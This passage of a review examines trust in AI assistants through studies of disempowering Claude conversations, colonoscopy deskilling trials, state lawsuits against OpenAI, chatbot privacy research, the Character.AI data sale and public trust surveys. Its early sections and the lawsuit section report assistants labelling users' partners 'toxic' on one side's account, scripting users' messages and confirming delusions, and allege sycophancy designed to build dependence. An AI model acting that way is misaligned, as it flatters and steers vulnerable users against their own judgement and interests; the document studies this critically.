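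Conversations about values and actions were more likely to stay at the same level. Some users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Others had Claude write their messages to someone they were dating, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They then came back for the next message. Users seldom pushed back, but did so somewhat more often over actions than values.

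People who treated Claude as an authority, or who showed any of the other amplifying factors, had higher rates of disempowerment potential. This fits the claim that trusting users are more exposed to harm, but only weakly supports it. The same model rated both the amplifying factors and disempowerment potential from the same text, and a user repeatedly writing "tell me what to do" is evidence of both deference and distorted action. People in a crisis may also both defer more and face more difficult decisions.

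### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers tracked changes over time using conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

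People began asking Claude about more personal subjects, which may explain part of the rise. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The sharp rise came at about the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on their release, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

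A change in which conversations people rate could by itself raise the percentage that are risky. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 300 are complaints about faulty code. If the code improves and 200 of those complaints disappear, the 20 risky conversations rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent of the total. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed to the rise and don't attribute it to any one of them. The figures therefore don't show that Claude itself became more likely to mislead people.

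### What users approve of

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across subjects. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, people would presumably have marked these conversations down if they had found them unpleasant. The result is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred an AI that endorsed their behaviour.

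Since developers can train assistants on such ratings, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. To imitate stronger and stronger training, they picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of replies. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so training on these scores would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have fixed it either.

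Some of the replies classed as disempowering look harmless. In one conversation, at one in the afternoon, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured a reply that tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply also says to eat first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. An AI grader classed only the first reply as disempowering, though many people would prefer that reply and lose nothing by following it. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently because one included a phrase like "but you know best".

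### When users said they regretted it

Opus also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). It found no signs of distorted value judgements.

The cases of distorted action include users who sent a message that Claude had written or coached them on, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative, and then came back upset. The summary of one group of about 50 cases has users saying "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their own intuition. (An AI wrote the summaries, and the quotations in them are illustrative rather than exact.)

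In these few cases, unlike in the other ratings, the users themselves judged that something went wrong. The cases also bear on the objection that people who hand over a decision have simply chosen to, because these users did choose to and later wished they hadn't. However, many of them had just been rejected or blocked, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so a user saying that a message "wasn't me" is better evidence of disempowerment than a user saying that it went badly.

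Most users with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. Some ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. In the rated conversations, users with such beliefs also gave more thumbs up than average, so the people an assistant has misled most may be the least likely to complain.

Critics of the case against misplaced trust predicted that users would seldom regret deferring to an assistant. These figures can't settle whether the critics were right. Sharma and colleagues regard them as a lower bound, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to the chat and say so.

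### Limits of the ratings

The figures for potential do not show how many people were harmed. A user whom Claude told to leave a partner may have ignored the advice, or may have been right to leave. The researchers could not see the person's other conversations or what happened afterwards. They also had nothing to compare the rates with. Friends also call people's partners toxic after hearing only one side, and nobody knows whether Claude does so more often.

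The AI rater is a further source of error. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. That is good agreement for such subjective questions, but even a small error rate matters when real cases are rare. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 per cent of the conversations it rated. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 200, about half of its severe cases would be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule this out. A separate check found errors in the other direction too, with the screening model discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

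Some of the cases that Opus flagged also seem to belong in a different category. In one group with moderate potential for distorted actions, users asked for complete news articles, many with instructions to evade AI-writing detectors. Those articles may well have misled readers, but there is little sign that the users acted against their own values.

All the data come from one company's product, and most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, although it published findings that reflect badly on Claude. The researchers released their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study on other assistants.

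Deference can be harmless, as Sharma and colleagues say. Patients who defer to a doctor aren't harmed if the doctor acts in what the patients would consider their own interest. Anthropic goes further in its summary, saying that users "are not being passively manipulated" but are "voluntarily ceding" their judgement. The conversations do show users asking for verdicts and scripts. But a user who asks whether her husband is manipulative may think she is getting an impartial opinion when Claude is merely agreeing with her. Hidden steering is also hard to detect from transcripts. In the book-buying experiment, few people noticed that the assistant was promoting some books, and an AI rater reading only the conversation could have missed it too.

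### Skill after the AI is gone

Single conversations can't show whether people who rely on AI get worse at doing things themselves. Researchers can test this by measuring people's work before they start using AI and again when they have to work without it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists inspect the bowel with a camera and remove growths that could become cancerous. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on the video and isn't a chat assistant. The skill involved is mostly noticing.

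*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known study, which Budzyń and colleagues carried out at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. According to The ASCO Post, each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

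The true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the study only compared two periods, another change between them, such as in the mix of patients, could also have caused the fall. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the reason.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

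| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also called that study's results reassuring.

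The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish trial. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors may have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

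Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make people less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, which still takes them where they want to go. In their view, a lost skill is disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who has an assistant write every message to his partner may be losing a skill of that kind, because the assistant has no access to his feelings. The endoscopists are a borderline case. With the AI on, they see as much as before, but with it off they may wrongly believe a patient's bowel is clear. People can also be disempowered without losing any skill, like the person in the forest example, who could have written the comment but didn't have time.

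Losing a skill can matter for trust even when the person's autonomy is intact. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were better at resisting an advisor's false arguments when they already knew something about the question. Someone who can no longer do a task without an assistant is less likely to notice if the assistant gets worse at it, so their trust is less likely to fall when it should.

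### Lawsuits over delusion and self-harm

Court cases follow a few people for much longer than one conversation, but they begin as one side's account. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They say ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them.

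According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. The complaints cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. Experiments have shown that agreeable answers can increase trust. They can't establish what OpenAI intended, but internal documents might.

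OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts on further safeguards and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports company figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe typical teenage users and are compatible with a small number spending hours a day on it in a crisis. The lawsuits are about people like that.

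The eight lawsuits are not independent findings, because the states coordinated them and share the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix also found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and Texas followed on 23 October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Separately, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits on 14 October for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, following a dozen earlier suits.

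A well-documented case can establish that something is possible. For example, a transcript of an assistant confirming a user's delusion over several weeks shows that the assistant can do this, whatever its developer's tests found. A case can also show the order of events, including what the user believed before the first conversation and whether the assistant ever suggested getting help. Sharma and colleagues could not see users' earlier history or what happened afterwards.

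It is much harder to show from a case that the assistant caused the harm. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If one in 10,000 of them developed delusions in a year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, more than 80,000 people would be affected, and many would probably tell ChatGPT about it. Some of their transcripts would look like those in the lawsuits even if ChatGPT had made no difference to the illness. Signs that the assistant did make a difference would include that the user had begun to doubt the delusion but stopped when the assistant confirmed it, or that the user acted on a specific instruction from the assistant.

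Court cases also can't show how common the harm is, because people whom an assistant talked out of a delusion don't sue. The courts may not need to know, because the states are suing mainly over what OpenAI told consumers. A judge could find its safety claims deceptive without deciding how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

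## What users disclose to chatbots, and why

People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, so Sharma and colleagues had good reason to protect the privacy of the Claude users they studied. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, cite *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 analysis of real chat logs, which found that users often raise sensitive topics and give away email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations. ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other identifying details.

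Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT and found that 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with it, 35 per cent their personal finances, 21 per cent relationships and 13 per cent legal questions, while 27 per cent had sought mental health support. The survey counted topics rather than disclosures, so someone who asked how much vitamin D is in an egg would have discussed health while revealing almost nothing about themselves.

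### What a conversation gives away

A reader can often work out more from a chat than the user meant to reveal. Researchers can measure how much more only if they know the facts about the user, which chat logs seldom contain, so Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used artificial conversations in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play people seeking support, based on 240 profiles from an American health survey, and told it to treat personal details as private by default. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 also read each finished conversation and tried to guess 21 facts about the person, such as their age, job and whether they were having counselling.

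On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 facts, and its first guess was right for about seven. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones. When the researchers ran the same model on transcripts of real counselling sessions, it also found evidence for about nine facts, but not the same nine. The table shows how often it found enough evidence to guess.

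| Fact about the person | Artificial chats | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Whether they are having counselling | 94.2% | 87.7% |
| How depressed they are | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 25.9% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Region of the country | 0.4% | 12.3% |

The artificial users talked about their symptoms but revealed much less about the rest of their lives. Real people mention a husband or a school-leaving exam in passing, and such details help to identify them. But the real sessions were with human counsellors, so neither set of sessions shows what real people tell chatbots.

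Wang and colleagues emphasise that 239 of the 240 artificial conversations revealed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health. The simulated users had come to talk about their mental health, which makes this figure less alarming. When the model guessed sexual orientation, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but some of those correct guesses took no insight, since "straight" is the right guess for most people.

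The combination of facts is more worrying. In the most revealing conversation, the model got 11 facts right on the first attempt and 15 when allowed three guesses at each. Together they described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treats patients in a hospital and has anxiety and depression, which might be enough for a colleague to recognise her without a name.

### Why people open up

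For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Ten described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a college student with a part-time job, had wanted a counsellor but couldn't afford one. Another, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends nearby, few therapists to choose from and some bad experiences with those she had seen.

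Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, heard similar accounts from 18 American users and followed some of them for months. One user couldn't afford an online therapy service, even at a reduced rate. Most users began by asking a chatbot for help with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing.

People also confided in chatbots to avoid being judged. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person". A participant in the other study felt judged by people even while knowing that those people weren't judging them. Others didn't want to be the friend who always has problems.

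The chatbot's resemblance to a person also matters. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to share personal information with chatbots that seemed empathetic or disclosed things about themselves. So chatbots appeal to people partly because they respond like a person and partly because they aren't one. A warm manner could increase disclosure by making people trust the developer with their data or by making it easier to keep talking. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the chatbot's manner and measure both what people reveal and what they think will happen to that information.

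Seven of the 21 people in Kwesi and colleagues' study believed that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, protected their chats. HIPAA binds healthcare providers and certain firms that work for them, and it doesn't cover most chatbots. One man reasoned that a chatbot with access to so much research must also follow "the same procedures and laws". A college student remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained something similar. Kwesi and colleagues suggest that participants took humanlike empathy as a sign of humanlike accountability.

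### Is misplaced trust the cause?

If misplaced trust causes privacy loss, what people disclose should depend on how much they trust the chatbot as well as on what they need help with. The clearest evidence for misplaced trust comes from the seven who believed they had legal protection, because they relied on a safeguard that didn't exist. But one of them, the student, also had no money for a counsellor and said she had put immediate relief ahead of distant risks, so it's unclear whether correcting her belief about the law would have changed what she typed.

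Many other users disclose sensitive information without expecting it to stay private. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails. Respondents averaged 40 when asked whether their chats would stay private, on a scale where 0 is strong disagreement and 50 is neutral. If trust means expecting privacy, the average respondent did not trust chatbots. Almost half had nevertheless discussed health with ChatGPT.

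Answers to the privacy question varied widely, though, so many respondents probably did expect privacy. If they were also the ones who discussed their health, trust might explain much of the disclosure. The published averages can't rule this out because they don't show how the people who discussed their health answered the privacy question.

People can tell a chatbot something and still object to its going further without being inconsistent. Respondents were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history to personalise replies (63 out of 100) but not to let chatbots read their email (17). They seem to have accepted that the service would use what they told it, much as patients accept that a doctor will take notes.

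Respondents disliked having their chats passed on. Each judged 30 invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Even when users had consented in advance and identifying details had been removed, the estimated rating for appropriateness was only 41 out of 100. Failing to tell users lowered it by about four points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by two. It made no detectable difference whether a hospital or an insurance company received the chats. Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about procedure than about who receives the chats. But the effects of procedure were small too, and half the respondents finished the survey within 17.5 minutes, so some may have skimmed the cases.

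Some people disclose because they have given up on privacy. Eleven of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed took no precautions, some for more than one reason. Five thought precautions were pointless, seven saw possible harm but cared more about feeling better now, and five hoped their data would help improve AI for others. A similarly resigned user in Vecchione and colleagues' study reasoned that if companies were going to take the data anyway, it might as well bring some benefit in return. The researchers argue that continued use is not evidence of trust, which is plainly true of users like this one.

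Resignation is also a problem for defining a loss of privacy as information going somewhere the person didn't expect. One woman assumed that whoever ran ChatGPT was probably selling what she said about her mental health. If she was right, she lost no privacy under that definition, because she expected the sale. Tran and colleagues instead use a theory called contextual integrity, under which a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Selling what she said could then wrong her even though she expected it.

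Another explanation is that people aren't thinking about privacy at all. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computing students everyday tasks on an imitation of ChatGPT, such as finding a rule in a housing contract. The documents contained invented names, addresses and Social Security numbers, which the students were to treat as real. Nobody told them the study was about privacy. Eight showed no sign of considering privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details.

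In a later session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send such details, and offered to remove, replace or blur them. Of the nine who tried, three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all. Only one student looked for sensitive details that the panel had missed, such as bank account numbers. The students may have been careless because the data wasn't theirs, and they all used the panel second, when they knew the tasks better. Still, several said the panel had made them notice what they were sharing.

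Whether this counts as misplaced trust depends on the definition of trust. The students hadn't formed a belief that their data was safe. But Nguyen describes trust as relying on something without questioning it, and pasting in a whole contract without thinking about where it goes fits that description well. So misplaced trust looks like a weak general explanation for disclosure if it means a false belief about privacy, and a stronger one if it includes not thinking about privacy.

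The distinction matters for remedies. Vecchione and colleagues doubt that warning users will achieve much, because their participants already knew the risks and lacked alternatives. Nezhad and colleagues' panel did change what people sent, but mostly by removing details the task didn't require. Someone asking who repairs the boiler, for example, doesn't need to give a Social Security number. But someone who wants help with depression has to mention it, and the man on warfarin has to mention the drug.

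People who take precautions may overestimate how well they work. Ten of Kwesi and colleagues' participants withheld or disguised details, and said this made them far more comfortable confiding in the chatbot. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked it to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book. If a model can reconstruct much of a person's profile without their name, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, disguises like hers may lead people to reveal more information than the disguises protect.

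### What happens to the chats

Of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 17 had only a vague idea of what happens to their chats, and 13 never read privacy policies. Nezhad and colleagues report that OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to train its models by default. Users can opt out, but research cited in the same paper found the setting hard to discover, and none of the paper's ten student participants looked for it until the panel pointed it out. Training on chats is also risky because models can memorise passages of their training text, which another user may be able to extract.

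How long a developer keeps a chat can depend on things users wouldn't expect to matter. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a conversation longer if the user has rated it, even if they only gave a thumbs up to a comforting reply. Users also worry that human reviewers will read what they wrote. Vecchione and colleagues note that developers have broad access to conversations that feel private, and that users can protect themselves only with the settings a developer chooses to offer. Some of their participants used Claude instead of ChatGPT for personal matters because they preferred Anthropic's stated privacy policy. That is a sensible way to decide whom to trust, provided users notice when the policy changes.

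Courts can obtain chats by subpoena. American law gives special protection to what patients tell a licensed therapist, but not to what they tell a chatbot. If a user turns to a chatbot for comfort during a divorce, those chats might therefore become evidence in the case.

Chats can become public by accident too. In 2023, private conversations with Google's chatbot Bard appeared in Google's search results because of a sharing feature. In August 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared there as well. Users had shared them without realising that anyone could find them, and some contained passport numbers and medical records. Tran and colleagues also mention WotNot, a chatbot provider that exposed more than 340,000 records in 2024 by leaving them on an unprotected cloud system.

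### The sale of Character.AI

A developer can also go bankrupt, and its users' chats then become an asset it can sell. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were children. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they told the court that it would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included internet addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Maryland's attorney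 general: "Children trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

State attorneys general said that Character.AI had "promised users they would never sell" their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). States had earlier set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Its offer depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users again, and the contract's privacy promises would end once the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

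Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at over $32 million and listed the brand, apps and AI models among the assets. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with some legal claims, for $20 million. The sale still needed approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

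| | Under the deal announced in December |
|---|---|
| Platform, apps and AI models | Go to Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts and data | Go with the platform |
| Minors' accounts and data | Stay out of the sale |

24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports that minors' data is excluded from the sale, which meets part of the attorneys general's objection. By their figures, the sale still includes data from about 19 million American accounts. If the company goes by the age on the account, it will also sell the chats of children who signed up as adults. Excluding data from the sale doesn't delete it. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in 2025, but the attorneys general say it still had chat histories from their accounts a year later.

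Users who believed the company's promise not to sell their chats had some reason to trust it. Whether the company could keep that promise depended partly on its finances, which nobody could judge from a chat window. When the chats are sold, users who doubted the promise are no better protected, because their chats go to the same buyer. Their doubt could have helped only if it had led them to type less.

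## Surveys: has public trust moved with reliability?

Surveys of trust in AI can reach tens of thousands of people in many countries, and researchers can repeat them to see whether trust changes as systems improve. But most ask about "AI" and leave each respondent to decide what that means. They also seldom separate trust in a system from trust in its developer. A Character.AI user could have been wrong to trust the developer with their chats even if they were right to think the chatbot was good company.

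### Three figures and the people they cover

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The researchers were at the University of Melbourne, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the work. Three of their figures don't all cover the same people, so together they don't show that most people distrust AI, use it carelessly and suffer for it.

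| Finding | Who answered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 46% are willing to trust AI | All respondents | Being at least "somewhat willing" |
| 66% have relied on AI output without evaluating it | Employees who use AI at work | Having ever done so, even "rarely" |
| 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI | Employees who use AI at work | Having ever done so, even "rarely" |

The first figure combines answers about several kinds of system. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI (which includes chat assistants), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Of those asked about generative AI, 44 per cent were willing to trust it, compared with 52 per cent of those asked about medical AI.

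The other two figures are lower if answers of "rarely" are excluded. Of employees who used AI, 42 per cent had at least sometimes relied on its output without evaluating it, and 31 per cent had at least sometimes made mistakes. Employees were 67 per cent of the sample, and 73 per cent of them used AI at work, so the 66 per cent amounts to about a third of everyone surveyed. That group includes someone who once let an assistant shorten an email and didn't reread it, as well as an accountant who copies its tax figures every day.

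The figures also don't prove that people rely on AI they distrust. Of the employees surveyed, 53 per cent were willing to trust AI at work. If all of these people were users, they would make up nearly three-quarters of users, enough to account for all the unchecked reliance. The groups probably don't overlap completely, but the published totals can't show how many people both distrust AI and fail to check it.

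A person can say they don't trust AI and still rely on its output without checking it, because "trust in AI" covers much more than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues counted willingness to share information with a system as trust, along with willingness to rely on its output. For medical AI, 57 per cent would share their information and 48 per cent would rely on the result. Across all four subjects, 65 per cent thought AI systems were technically able, meaning accurate, reliable and helpful, but only 52 per cent thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. A woman who thinks an assistant is excellent at grammar, but that its developer will sell her data, might reasonably say she is unwilling to trust AI, and might still paste its corrections into a letter without reading them.

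### The fall in trust after 2022

In 17 of the countries, the researchers had asked some of the same questions in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between then and late 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 per cent, the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, and the share who felt worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent.

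This is poor evidence that people came to trust chat assistants less. The comparison covers only AI in general, medical AI and hiring AI, because the researchers hadn't asked about generative AI in 2022. What people understand by "AI" may also have changed. In 2022, they might have thought of film recommendations or a robot. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that by February 2026 chatbots were the first technology that came to mind for about three in ten Americans. Stated trust could have fallen because people were thinking of a different product, even if nobody had changed their mind about any particular system.

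Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more careful as they used AI more and saw its errors. If that were the main reason trust fell, we would expect it to have fallen most in the countries where use grew most. Their country figures for AI at work show almost the reverse.

| Country | Employees using AI at work, 2022 and 2024 | Average trust in AI at work (out of 7), 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
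| United States | 37% → 66% | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 37% → 60% | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| Australia | 36% → 59% | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| Canada | 34% → 58% | 4.1 → 3.9 |
| Brazil | 77% → 85% | 5.2 → 4.7 |
| Japan | 49% → 51% | 4.2 → 3.6 |

The other 11 countries broadly fit this pattern. Bad experiences may still have made some individuals warier. This might not show in the results, because each wave questioned different people, and a country's average can stay level while some people gain trust and others lose it. But something else probably caused much of the fall in Japan, where the number of employees using AI had barely risen.

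### Setting trust beside accuracy

To find out whether trust has followed reliability, researchers would need to give the same test to each generation of models and survey the public about those models at the same times. The available tests and surveys don't match this closely. Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions showed a large gain from one Claude model to the next, but both models came out long after the trust survey. The comparison of chatbots' advice on thyroid nodules in 2024 and 2025 is closer in time to the survey, and it found that some answers got better and others got worse. Neither test covers the medical and hiring systems in the survey, which are often different kinds of software from the models tested.

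Even if trust in chat assistants had fallen while their accuracy rose, people's judgement wouldn't necessarily have got worse. Suppose people think an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time when it is actually right 60 per cent of the time. Two years later, both figures are 80 per cent. People trust the assistant less than they did, but their trust now matches its accuracy. If they had instead started with a correct estimate of 60 per cent and dropped to 50 as the assistant rose to 80, they would now trust it too little.

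Gillespie and colleagues measured how many people are willing to rely on AI, not how accurate those people think it is, so their figures can't distinguish these cases. The 43 per cent who were willing in 2024 might have expected the system to be right nearly always or only slightly more often than not.

The best models' scores may also not reflect the reliability most people experience. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70 per cent used free public tools, and a developer's free version may run on a weaker model than its paid one. An employee whose free assistant keeps inventing references has good reason to distrust it, whatever the developer's best model can do.

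### Differences between countries

Trust varies far more between countries than it did over those two years. In the 17 countries that the researchers classed as emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in the advanced economies. The figure was 79 per cent in Nigeria and 25 per cent in Finland. In the emerging economies, 80 per cent of people used AI at least every few months, compared with 58 per cent in the advanced economies.

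The survey measured willingness to trust AI, which can reasonably differ between people who agree about its accuracy. A man on warfarin who lives hours from a pharmacist has more reason to accept an assistant's answer about ibuprofen than one who lives above a pharmacy. Gillespie and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may bring larger benefits where doctors are scarce. A difference in willingness to trust is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a difference in beliefs about accuracy. Many people in Lagos and Helsinki use the same assistants. If an assistant is equally accurate in both cities, and people in one think it much more accurate than people in the other do, at least one group must be wrong.

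That can't be the whole explanation, because beliefs about the systems differed too. In emerging economies 69 per cent of people considered AI systems trustworthy, compared with 52 per cent in advanced ones. Some of these beliefs were about institutions. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was a combination of belief that current laws make AI safe and confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. A Finn and a Nigerian could therefore agree on how often ChatGPT is right but trust it to different degrees because they disagree on whether anyone will hold OpenAI to account for its errors.

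The samples may also exaggerate the gap. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education, but they don't report adjusting for income. Across the whole survey, 69 per cent of people who described their income as high were willing to trust AI, compared with 32 per cent of those who described it as low. Only a very unrepresentative sample could produce the whole gap between Nigeria and Finland, but sampling could explain part of it.

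Accuracy may also differ between countries. If an assistant makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in Finnish because its developer had less Yoruba text to train it on, Nigerians who use it in Yoruba should trust it less than Finns do, other things being equal.

### The United States in 2026

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly without becoming hopeful about AI. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a figure of 33 per cent for 2024. Pew changed the question between the two surveys. It previously asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once and given up, so the new wording seems more likely to understate the rise than to exaggerate it.

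In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent a positive one. Respondents were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives (31 per cent negative, 23 per cent positive). A newer index had a similar result. In October, sentiment about AI among more than 7,300 adults averaged 42 on a scale from 0 to 100 (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

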